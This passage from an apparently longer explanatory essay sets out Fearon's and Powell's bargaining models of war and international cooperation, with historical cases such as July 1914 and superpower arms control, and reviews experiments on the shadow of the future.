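Some states have reasons to hide their strength rather than exaggerate it. Revealing a war plan could help the enemy counter it, and revealing a readiness to fight could make a government look like the aggressor. States may also fight to prove their strength or resolve. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to appear resolute in later disputes. He suggests that a small nation such as Finland or Chechnya may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue, and that a rising state may seek a war because others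 underestimate its strength.

### July 1914 and the Russo-Japanese War

Fearon uses the crisis before the First World War to show governments discounting each other's statements. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian leaders would have sounded just as firm if they had been bluffing.

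The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had reason to hide how strongly he supported Austria. If he revealed it, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he could lose support from the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion further against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

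The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia expected a weaker opponent to settle for less and made no real concessions. Japan could not correct this belief, because Russia had no reason to trust Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed. *Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905*, a later study in *Foreign Policy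 Analysis*, lists a commitment problem among the war's primary causes.

Fearon used his cases to suggest that his mechanisms matter in practice, but he did not estimate how often they cause wars. He also gave some evidence against one version of the argument. If secrets about military strength were often important, rational leaders who saw an opponent stand firm would infer that it was stronger than they had thought, and would lower their estimates of their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He concluded that leaders' limited ability to analyse a war might explain disagreements about strength better than secrets do.

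### War against a rival that is growing stronger

States can also fight when nothing is hidden. A *commitment problem* arises when both parties prefer a deal to fighting, but one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon argues that preventive war is an example.

Suppose A and B divide territory worth 1 in each of two periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. A war in the first period decides who holds the territory in both, and costs each side 0.1. If A attacks at once, the states can expect:

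- for A: 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5
- for B: 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3

If A waits, it can get at most the whole territory in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, B could fight for that period's stake and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so B will leave A no more than 0.3. Peace therefore gives A at most 1.3, and A attacks.

Some deals would give both sides more than they expect from war. For example, if A held 0.8 of the territory in both periods, A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4. B would promise this in the first period, but in the second, keeping the promise would give B 0.2, while fighting would give it 0.7. A knows this in advance, so it won't believe the promise.

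The states can avoid war if the shift in power is small enough. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could keep as much as 0.6 in the second period. Peace could then give A up to 1.6, enough for the states to find a deal. In this example, war is unavoidable only if A's chance falls below 0.4.

In Fearon's own version, the periods go on forever and the rising state makes all the demands. Its chance of winning increases once, from p1 to p2. If d is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war, the declining state attacks when:

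d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)²

With d = 0.9 and a war that costs the declining state as much as the whole territory is worth for one period (c = 1), the right-hand side is 0.01. If p1 is 0.50, a rise to 0.57 is enough to cause war. Such a small change can matter because the winner keeps the territory forever, while both sides bear the cost of the war only once.

The declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon's example is the American-led war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, but it would not have invaded the country. Even if each state knows exactly what the other wants, they can still be unable to trust each other, because whichever becomes stronger will have a reason to ask for more.

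A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its future strength. In the two-period example, B could avoid the attack by limiting its growth so that A's chance of winning never fell below 0.4. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack.

Fearon also finds a preventive motive in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and both they and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and so destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to take a risk they had misjudged.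 He does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

### The advantage of striking first

Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate. States face a similar problem when attacking first makes a side much more likely to win.

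Suppose that in the same territorial dispute, with costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, A wins with probability 0.70 if it attacks first and 0.50 if B does. A will then keep the peace only if it has at least 0.60 of the territory, and B only if A has at most 0.65. The range of stable deals has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.05. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 0.65 and B will allow at most 0.60, so no deal is stable. This happens when the gap between the two probabilities is larger than the total cost of war. Giving A 0.625 would still be better for both than a war in which they attack at the same moment, but each would do even better by breaking the agreement with a surprise attack.

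Fearon distinguishes this from other things people call an offensive advantage. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, war becomes less attractive to states that care most about survival, and the range may even widen.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often leaves states with no stable deal. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. They did not worry about who would strike first until late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in striking first. Fearon thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes hidden information or a stake that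 is hard to divide more dangerous.

### Territory that brings power

Conceding territory that has military value can change the balance of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have caused or contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid.

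Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that states usually need not fight over such territory, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. In his model, A proposes a division in each period, and B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning depends on the territory it held in the previous period. If this chance changes smoothly as territory changes hands, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium involves no war, because A can always find a slice of territory small enough that B would rather give it up than fight.

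The alternative can be nearly as bad for B. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. A then takes another c(1 − d)² of the territory in every period, where c is B's cost of war. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, A takes 1% each period, so if B starts with half the territory, it loses all of it in about fifty periods without a war.

If gaining a little territory near an even division only slightly changes a state's odds of winning a war, concessions lead from almost any starting point to a stable, roughly equal division. If it changes the odds a lot, the state that starts ahead gradually takes all or nearly all of the other's land.

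A small concession can lead to war if it shifts power sharply. Fearon imagines two states, A and B, separated by a river. Each can defend itself while it controls its own bank, but whichever gets across will certainly win. Suppose A is slightly stronger and would rather fight than accept the river as the border. A little land on the far bank might satisfy A, if it could bind itself to stop there. But once across, A could demand everything, so B prefers to fight at the river. War can also occur when territory can be divided only into fixed pieces, because even the smallest concession then shifts power by a definite amount.

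If the two states are equally good at turning territory into military strength, these wars occur only when power is moderately unequal. When power is nearly equal, each state prefers the existing border to war. When one state is far weaker, it does not want to fight, and the stronger one already holds almost everything. This gives a reason for the old belief that an imbalance of power causes wars, but only for disputes over things that are a source of power.

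### Indivisible stakes and the lottery reply

The remaining explanation in the 1995 article drops the assumption that the states can divide the stake. If only a few settlements are possible, all of them may lie outside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because a payment or a concession on another issue can usually compensate the state that gets less. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

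States could even take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among themselves and so avoided wars. When France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince should take the Spanish throne, probably no one suggested that the two candidates alternate. Spaniards would have rejected this because of custom and domestic politics, not because of anything inherent in a throne. Fearon therefore thinks we should ask what prevents leaders from creating intermediate settlements.

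In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell took this further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. War over an indivisible stake already works like a costly lottery. Suppose A and B agree to award the whole territory by a draw that A wins with probability 0.6, its chance of winning a war. A then expects 0.60 instead of the 0.50 it would expect from war, and B expects 0.40 instead of 0.25, because both keep the same odds and avoid the cost of fighting.

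Whichever state loses the draw would rather fight than accept the result, because losing leaves it with nothing, while war has an expected value of 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The states have no way to bind themselves to the result, so he classifies indivisibility as a commitment problem. The same reasoning covers leaders who like to gamble, since they too would prefer a peaceful lottery to a destructive one. On his account, there are two rational explanations for war, hidden information and commitment problems.

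### Large, rapid shifts in power

The term "commitment problem" would explain little if it covered every failure to keep a promise. Powell therefore looked for a cause common to preventive war, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory, and found it in large, rapid shifts in power.

A state that is weak now but growing must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting. It can hand over everything available in the current period, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it will then be able to win by force. War follows if:

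growth in what the rising state can secure by fighting > total value of peace − what both states can secure by fighting now

The right-hand side is what the states save by not fighting. In the two-period example, B could secure 0.3 by fighting in the first period or 0.7 by fighting in the second, an increase of 0.4. Peace is worth 2 in total, and war gives A 1.5 and B 0.3, so peace saves only 0.2. The increase is larger than the saving, so A attacks. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B's increase would be exactly 0.2, which is why 0.4 was the threshold. When the periods continue indefinitely, the formula also discounts the rising state's future payoff.

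Declining to strike first also shifts power, because it gives the other side the chance to strike. Conceding strategic territory shifts power because the other side then holds that territory. Powell shows that the same condition accounts for war in both cases, but he corrects the 1996 result on sudden jumps. In that model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough, because the one-off loss from war becomes tiny compared with the whole future. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction k of what the states are fighting over. If the state making the offers is content with the present division, only a jump of at least k ÷ (1 − k) is sure to cause war. With k = 0.2, the probability of winning must change by at least 0.25, and few hills or river crossings could change it that much. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a small jump can still be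 enough.

The condition also answers a criticism Fearon had expected, that anarchy and secrecy can't explain why some disputes end in war and others do not, because both are always present in international politics. He agreed, and replied that models of each mechanism would show which variables matter. The speed of a power shift and the cost of war are two such variables, and both differ from one dispute to another.

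Powell describes two further ways to reach war without hidden information. In the first, a faction in power may fight if victory would help it stay there, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. Its domestic rivals can't commit to compensating it for giving up the war. In the second, states may fight to avoid the expense of deterring each other. Most models count the losses from fighting but not what states spend on staying armed. Suppose two very patient states together spend 20% of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 15%. At least one of them then prefers war, even if attacking brings no military advantage. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

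### When knowing more leads to war

Powell had a second reason for explaining war by commitment problems rather than hidden information. In the usual models of hidden information, the states would settle if they knew everything about each other. A state content with the status quo would then always rather concede enough to satisfy a rival than fight it, however much the rival wanted. He thinks this gives a strange account of 1939. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made concessions that might have satisfied a less ambitious leader, but it became more willing to fight as it learned more about him. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

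Germany was also uncertain, which may have affected when the war began. Hitler called off an attack on Poland planned for 26 August 1939 within hours of ordering it, after he learned that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He still hoped Britain would stay out. By the summer of 1940 he could have had little doubt that Britain would stand firm, and he attacked it for that reason. Powell concludes that the two countries would eventually have fought even with full information, though he acknowledges that this is a judgement about events that never happened.

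Hidden information is also a poor explanation for why long civil wars continue, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell still thinks hidden information is present in most conflicts, and he expects many wars to combine it with a commitment problem.

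Neither Fearon nor Powell gives much weight to the number of possible agreements as a cause of war. In 1995, Fearon discussed a situation in which two states prefer the same peaceful outcome and each would attack only if it expected the other to. He thought it far-fetched that they would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were their only problem. Powell mentions in a footnote that Fearon later suggested coordination problems to him as a further explanation. Powell replies that if a game has a peaceful equilibrium that everyone prefers, a wasteful equilibrium is a weak explanation for war without a good theory of why the parties would play it.

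These objections are weaker when the parties rank the peaceful equilibria differently. In the mixed equilibrium of the insist-or-concede game, A and B go to war 36% of the time, yet neither would switch to the peaceful equilibrium that favours the other.

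## Fearon's 1998 model: how haggling over terms delays cooperation

In 1998, Fearon turned from war to cooperation between states, such as arms control and trade, and gave disagreement over terms a much larger role. He argued against *cooperation theory*, 1980s work by Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others on how states can cooperate without a world government to enforce their agreements.

Cooperation theorists usually represented a dispute as a game with two choices for each state, and most thought different issues needed different games. In a *coordination* game, the states mainly need to settle on the same arrangement, and neither has much reason to break it afterwards. Conventions on radio and air traffic were the standard examples. In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both states do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The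 political scientist Arthur Stein classified the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons, as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperation theorists were hopeful about repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. If one state shoots down another's spy satellites, the other can retaliate in kind, and that threat may be enough to protect both states' satellites. This works only if the states care enough about later payoffs. Axelrod called the importance of later payoffs the *shadow of the future*, which is long when states discount those payoffs only a little. The theorists concluded that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely.

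Fearon replied that states nearly always face both problems, because they must first bargain over the terms of a treaty and then keep each other from cheating on it. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma describes only the second task, since its "cooperate" option stands for a deal whose terms are already settled.

### A model with two phases

In Fearon's model, states 1 and 2 can adopt one of two deals, x or y. Deal x gives state 1 a payoff of x each year and state 2 a payoff of 1 − x, while deal y gives them y and 1 − y. Since x is larger than y, state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. For instance, x could be a trade deal in which state 2 lowers its barriers to a product that comes mainly from state 1, and y the same deal without that concession.

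The states begin in a *bargaining phase*, in which each chooses how long to hold out for the deal it prefers. The first to quit accepts the other's preferred deal. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*, whether or not anyone is fighting. Until the states agree, state 1 loses c1 per year and state 2 loses c2.

The costs in Fearon's model are costs of non-cooperation, and war is only one form of it. Most of his examples are arms races, trade barriers and poor diplomatic relations. Neither state in the model can win by force, and each can get its preferred deal only by outlasting the other. The model therefore explains why cooperation starts late. It applies to war only where the parties are already fighting while they wait, as in a long civil war.

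Once a state concedes, the *enforcement phase* begins, and the states play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If both keep the deal, they receive *z* and 1 − *z*. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets a payoff of *a* > 1 per year and the other loses more than *a*. If both cheat, they again lose *c*1 and *c*2. The *detection lag* Δ is the time a state takes to notice cheating and respond. Without this lag, neither state could gain by cheating.

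Fearon assumes that states punish cheating with a *grim trigger*, under which both stop cooperating forever once either has seen the other cheat. He chose it for convenience and reports that no substantive result depends critically on it.

Both states discount the future at a rate r. With r = 0.10, a payoff a year away is worth about 10% less than the same payoff today. A payoff of z every year forever is worth z ÷ r today. The lower r is, the more the states value future payoffs, which is what a longer "shadow of the future" means.

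### Which deals will hold

If state 1 keeps the deal, it can expect z ÷ r. If it cheats, it gets a for as long as the detection lag lasts, and pays c1 from then on. The appendix to Fearon's article compares the two. State 1 keeps the deal if

z ÷ r ≥ [a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1 × e^(−rΔ)] ÷ r

Rearranging gives a limit on the product of the discount rate and the detection lag:

- for state 1: rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c1) ÷ (a − z)]
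- for state 2: rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c2) ÷ (a − 1 + z)]

A deal holds if it passes both tests. Patience and quick detection help, as cooperation theorists had argued, but the terms matter too. Suppose x = 0.7, y = 0.3, both costs are 0.2, and cheating yields a = 5. Either deal leaves one state with 0.3, and that state has more to gain from cheating. With r = 0.10, it will keep the deal only if the detection lag is no longer than about a year. An even split, with 0.5 for each, would hold with a lag of up to nearly a year and a half.

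A state that suffers more from non-cooperation will accept worse terms. If the disadvantaged state's cost were 0.6 instead of 0.2, it would keep the same deal with a lag of up to 1.75 years. Fearon treats a low cost of non-cooperation as a form of power. A powerful state may refuse to honour any deal that disadvantages it, so only deals in its favour are worth discussing.

Haggling matters when both deals would hold. If only one would hold, the state that dislikes that deal gains nothing by waiting. If neither would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously.

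### How long the states hold out

Suppose state 1 is deciding whether to hold out a moment longer. Waiting costs it y + c1 per year, because it forgoes the y it could have by conceding and also pays the cost of non-cooperation. If state 2 gives in, state 1 gets the better deal forever instead of the worse one, a prize worth (x − y) ÷ r. In a mixed equilibrium, state 1 leaves its quitting time to chance, so conceding and waiting must be worth the same to it. If h2 is the rate at which state 2 concedes, this requires:

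h2 × (x − y) ÷ r = y + c1, so h2 = r(y + c1) ÷ (x − y)

The same reasoning for state 2 gives the rate at which state 1 concedes:

h1 = r(1 − x + c2) ÷ (x − y)

Both rates are constant. A state that has held out for three years is no more likely to give in during the fourth. The standoff ends when either state concedes, so the rates add up, and the average delay is 1 divided by their sum:

average delay = (x − y) ÷ (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

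With x = 0.7, y = 0.3, both costs at 0.2 and r = 0.10, each state concedes at a rate of 0.125 per year. The combined rate is 0.25, so the average delay is 4 years. If r falls to 0.02, the average delay rises to 20 years. The delay is shorter when the two deals are closer together. If x were 0.55 and y were 0.45, it would average only about nine months at r = 0.10.

Fearon gives a milder example to show that the model can also predict a short standoff. He sets x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and r = 0.10. Each state gains 5 a year by accepting the worse deal and 6 by getting the better one, so winning the standoff is worth only 20% more than losing it. The formula gives an average delay of 1 ÷ (0.10 × 10), or one year. The probability of agreement within the first year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, which is the figure he reports.

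### The two effects of a longer shadow

The table returns to the deals x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, with both costs at 0.2 and a = 5.

| Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which both deals hold | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 years | 0.8 years | 71% |
| 0.10 | 1.0 years | 4 years | 22% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 years | 20 years | 5% |

Suppose it takes six months to detect cheating. At a discount rate of 0.50, neither deal would hold, so the states never bargain seriously and the delay in the first row does not arise. At 0.10 or 0.02, both deals would hold, but the states may spend years deciding which to adopt. Cooperation lasts only if the shadow of the future is long enough, but lengthening it beyond that point may delay the start of cooperation.

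Patience has this effect because a state that cares about the distant future gains more by holding out for the better deal, and loses little by agreeing next year instead of today. Each state will therefore be indifferent between conceding and waiting only if it expects the other to give in more slowly.

The same reasoning applies when cooperation can last only a limited time. Central banks that want to steady a currency this month would lose most of the benefit by haggling for weeks, whereas governments writing the rules of a permanent trade body have far more at stake in the terms. Fearon concludes that the more durable states expect an international institution to be, the harder it may be for them to agree on its design. The political scientist Duncan Snidal had suggested in 1985 that states might care more about the terms when the future matters more to them, but he expected the stability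 of coordination to outweigh this effect.

More patient states delay longer, but they don't lose a larger share of the deal's value. In the equilibrium with the most delay, each state is willing to concede at once, so its expected payoff equals what it would get by conceding, 0.3 ÷ r. With r = 0.10, that is 3 for each state and 6 in total, out of the 10 available from immediate agreement. With r = 0.02, the total is 30 out of 50. The states lose 40% in both cases because patient states mind waiting less. People who bear the costs of an arms race but discount the future more than their leaders do would mind the longer wait more.

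### When each side hides its costs

So far both states know c1 and c2, which Fearon calls an implausibly strong assumption. With known costs, the mixed equilibrium is also odd, because how fast a state concedes depends on the other state's cost, not its own. Raising c2 from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example makes state 1 the more powerful state. State 2 now loses more by waiting, so it will keep waiting only if state 1 is more likely to yield than before. State 1's rate of conceding therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.225, while state 2's does not change, and the more powerful state gives in first 64% of the time.

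Fearon's other version of the model avoids this. He sets x = 1 and y = 0, and draws each state's cost at random from between 1 and 2. Each state sees only its own cost. In the equilibrium he finds, a state with cost c holds out until time

t(c) = (1 ÷ r) × ln[c ÷ (2(c − 1))]

A state with the highest cost, 2, concedes immediately. With r = 0.10, a state with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 holds out for about 17. The state with the lower cost now always wins. Holding out is a costly signal, because a state that suffers badly from non-cooperation would concede sooner.

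Fearon gives the expected time until agreement as (ln 8 − 1) ÷ r, or about 1.08 ÷ r. That figure is too high because it is the average of the later of the two planned quitting times, while the standoff ends at the earlier one. Under his own strategy, the earlier time averages (1 − ln 2) ÷ r, or about 0.31 ÷ r. With r = 0.10, the expected wait is about 3 years instead of nearly 11. Both expressions are proportional to 1 ÷ r, so his main result still holds, and a fivefold fall in the discount rate makes the wait five times as long.

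Hidden costs also change the reason for the delay. In this version, the states hold out because neither knows which of them is stronger, so the delay comes from private information, as in the 1995 article, but in a slower contest. The delay comes purely from disagreement over terms only in the version with known costs.

### How far the delay depends on the assumptions

Even with known costs, the states need not wait at all. If state 1 expects state 2 never to give in, it does best to concede immediately, which makes standing firm the best choice for state 2. This is an equilibrium at any discount rate, and so is the reverse. In other equilibria, one state concedes at the outset with some probability, and a standoff follows only if it doesn't. Fearon's formula gives the average delay once the opening moment has passed without a concession. A longer shadow of the future therefore lengthens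 standoffs, but how often they occur depends on which equilibrium the states play, and the model doesn't determine that.

Fearon regards the restriction to two deals as probably his strongest assumption, because governments can usually offer to split the difference. He defends it by pointing out that negotiations often look like two sides waiting for each other to move. He adds that a new offer can be hard to produce, because a leader has to win over ministries and interest groups at home each time.

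If the states can make any offer they like and know each other's preferences, there may be no delay. In Rubinstein's model, the players agree at once, however patient they are. Motty Perry and Philip Reny later found that some delay can occur if players choose when to make offers and need time to react to them.

When bargainers have private information, theory doesn't settle whether they take longer to agree when delay hurts them less. Some economists have defended the *Coase conjecture*, which holds that they agree sooner, the opposite of Fearon's result. The conjecture holds under fairly narrow conditions: one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. When the two sides alternate offers, some equilibria fit the conjecture. Others resemble a war of attrition, in which tough bargainers wait to prove that they are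 tough, and must wait longer if waiting does them little harm. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul derived similar standoffs from uncertainty about the other side's bargaining strategy.

A third party can also shorten the wait, because a state that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. When Britain stalled over the Single European Act, which created the European Community's single market, the French and German leaders repeatedly raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own. Fearon compares this risk to a higher discount rate, since a state that may soon be shut out has less reason to wait for better terms.

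### Trade talks and the cases nobody sees

Fearon expected haggling to be more visible than fear of cheating in real negotiations, and found support in other scholars' case studies. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne saw little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy. Michael Webb concluded that governments coordinating their economic policies argued mainly about who would bear the burden of adjustment.

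Fearon's more detailed example is trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators ignored the deadlines they had set themselves. They made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. According to John Evans's history, the Americans had reason to delay until they were sure they could get nothing more, while others probably hoped that the United States could not let the talks fail. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even the deadlines set by Congress pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

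These cases fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which each side bluffs about the least it will accept. They do not show that negotiators would have settled sooner if they had cared less about the future.

Fearon also warned that case studies of this kind cannot show whether haggling or cheating is the bigger obstacle overall. Governments that expect an agreement to collapse may never start serious talks, or may sign something vague for show. Scholars who look for cases among serious negotiations will therefore miss many in which enforcement was the problem, which is a *selection effect*. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued that states may keep the treaties they sign only because they promise no more than they can enforce.

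### Arms control between the superpowers

To reduce the selection effect, Fearon studied US-Soviet arms control throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without serious talks. Both governments expected to face each other for a long time, so a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with good monitoring would predict cooperation.

Monitoring did matter. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it believed the inspectors would spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Khrushchev told him, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Arms control talks in the 1950s were largely for show, especially on the American side.

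Serious bargaining began once detection became possible. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could easily detect. In the SALT talks, reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. The main disputes were then about the number and placement of anti-missile systems, which missiles to count, and how many each side could keep.

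But Fearon doubted that monitoring was the main obstacle, even in the 1950s. He drew on a study by Matthew Evangelista, which found that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If so, there was no bargaining range, and the failure to agree was not a puzzle. Fearon thought that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the race as a costly contest that the United States could win by waiting. In June 1955, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and he did not want to give up that advantage without getting enough in return.

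The memo is good evidence that Dulles was thinking about holding out, but weaker evidence for the known-cost version of the model. Dulles was confident that the Soviet Union would tire first, and Soviet leaders who agreed with him would have had little reason to keep racing. Two governments that each expected to outlast the other would fit the hidden-cost version better. Evangelista also argued that the American military chiefs did not regard the race as costly and could block concessions. Fearon thought this claim too strong, but conceded that if it were true, the chiefs' opposition could also have been enough to produce the policy.

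Fearon had only a rough comparison as evidence for the effect of the shadow of the future. He took the expected lifetime of an agreement as a sign of how much the parties valued the future. Border settlements and constitutions are meant to last, and disputes over them often drag on. Russia and Japan have never settled their quarrel over the Kuril Islands, and both have lost trade and investment as a result. States agree much faster on joint currency operations or peacekeeping missions, which soon end. But borders and constitutions differ from currency operations in many other ways. Civil wars, for example, involve a severe commitment problem because a faction that gains control of the state may be able to destroy its rivals before they can punish it for breaking the settlement. Fearon acknowledged that discount rates are hard to measure and presented the comparison as preliminary.

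### Bargaining over gains and fearing them

Joseph Grieco and others explained failed cooperation differently, arguing that states turn down profitable deals because a partner may gain more from them. Fearon thought this *relative-gains problem* was easy to confuse with a bargaining problem, since in both, governments quarrel over who gets more.

In a bargaining problem, a state holds out because it wants a larger share of the benefits, whereas in a relative-gains problem it fears that its partner will gain more and use the advantage to threaten or extort it later. Relative gains are therefore a commitment problem, because the state would accept the deal if its partner could commit to not using its new strength this way. Retaliation may not help, since the state would be weaker by then.

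Fear of relative gains does not by itself rule out a deal, because the states could divide the benefits in a way that keeps their relative power unchanged. Fearon complained that those who stress relative gains had not explained why states could not do this. One answer is that the states cannot agree on the division, in which case relative gains prevent a deal only if there is also a bargaining problem. Another is that very cautious states, unsure how an agreement will affect their relative power, might prefer no deal to any division.

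The distinction changes how we read some well-known cases. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno studied American disputes with Japan over high technology. Both found governments fighting hard for advantage, but neither showed that leaders mainly feared military threats or economic extortion. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate worry was economic well-being. A government that wants its high-technology firms to prosper for that reason is bargaining over its share of the gains.

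### Experiments with longer horizons

Laboratory experiments can vary the shadow of the future directly by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether the game continues. The higher the chance of continuing, the more future payoffs matter. Pedro Dal Bó used this method with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2005 and found that people cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue, as cooperation theorists would expect. In two later experiments with other games, people cooperated less as that chance rose, but neither experiment tested Fearon's account of haggling.

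In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested the commitment problem from Fearon's 1995 article, in which a declining state fights before its rival becomes stronger. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or reject it and force a lottery for the whole resource, which cost each player a fifth of a round's resource. The proposer's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on. Half of the 72 subjects played with a 0.3 chance of continuing after each round and half with a 0.7 chance. The theory predicts that players will never reject the equilibrium first offer when the chance of continuing is 0.3 and will reject every first offer when it is 0.7.

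After some practice, subjects rejected 51% of first offers in the short-horizon game and 63% in the long-horizon game. The difference is in the predicted direction but could fairly easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.08). It was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where subjects rejected 45% in the short-horizon game and 61% in the long-horizon game. The rejection rate in the short-horizon game was high partly because proposers offered too little, 0.63 on average when the theory predicts 0.73. Tingley's results moderately support the claim that longer horizons worsen this commitment problem.

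*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tests a reason to fight that requires no prior shift in power. Two rivals must arm in every round to protect their shares, unless one eliminates the other. Fighting destroys resources now but saves the winner from arming later, much as in Powell's argument about the expense of deterrence. In the experiment, each pair competed for 100 points per round, and each player spent 30 on arming. Players could split the prize evenly or fight, which destroyed 30 points and gave the winner the whole prize in all later rounds, with no more arming. If either chose to fight, both had to. With these numbers, fighting earns more on average than splitting when the chance of another round is above one third.

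The 72 subjects chose to fight 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was 0.5 and 66% when it was 0.75. Both players in a pair chose peace 51%, 13% and 8% of the time, respectively. The effect is much larger than Tingley's. But McBride and Skaperdas fixed the peaceful settlement at an even split, so their subjects had no terms to disagree about. Tingley's subjects could make different offers, but the expected shift in power gave them a reason to fight that is absent from Fearon's 1998 model. A direct test of that model would offer subjects two workable deals, keep power constant, and measure how long they hold out as the horizon grows.

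Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) studied another effect of patience in an experiment based on Rubinstein's game. Subjects could make offers in quick succession, but each refusal delayed the payment by a week or a month. Patience proved to be a source of bargaining power. That result concerns who gets the better terms when one player is more patient than the other. In Fearon's model both states are equally patient, and the question is how long they wait.

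The shadow of the future is hard to measure outside the laboratory. In *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) studied when states bargain. Tingley says they assumed a longer shadow between states that belong to more of the same international organizations, have faster-growing economies, or have governments that do not face an election soon. He welcomed the attempt but doubted that these measures isolate the shadow of the future. For instance, belonging to the same organizations may also give governments more ways to settle a dispute.

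## Can many possible agreements cause war by themselves?

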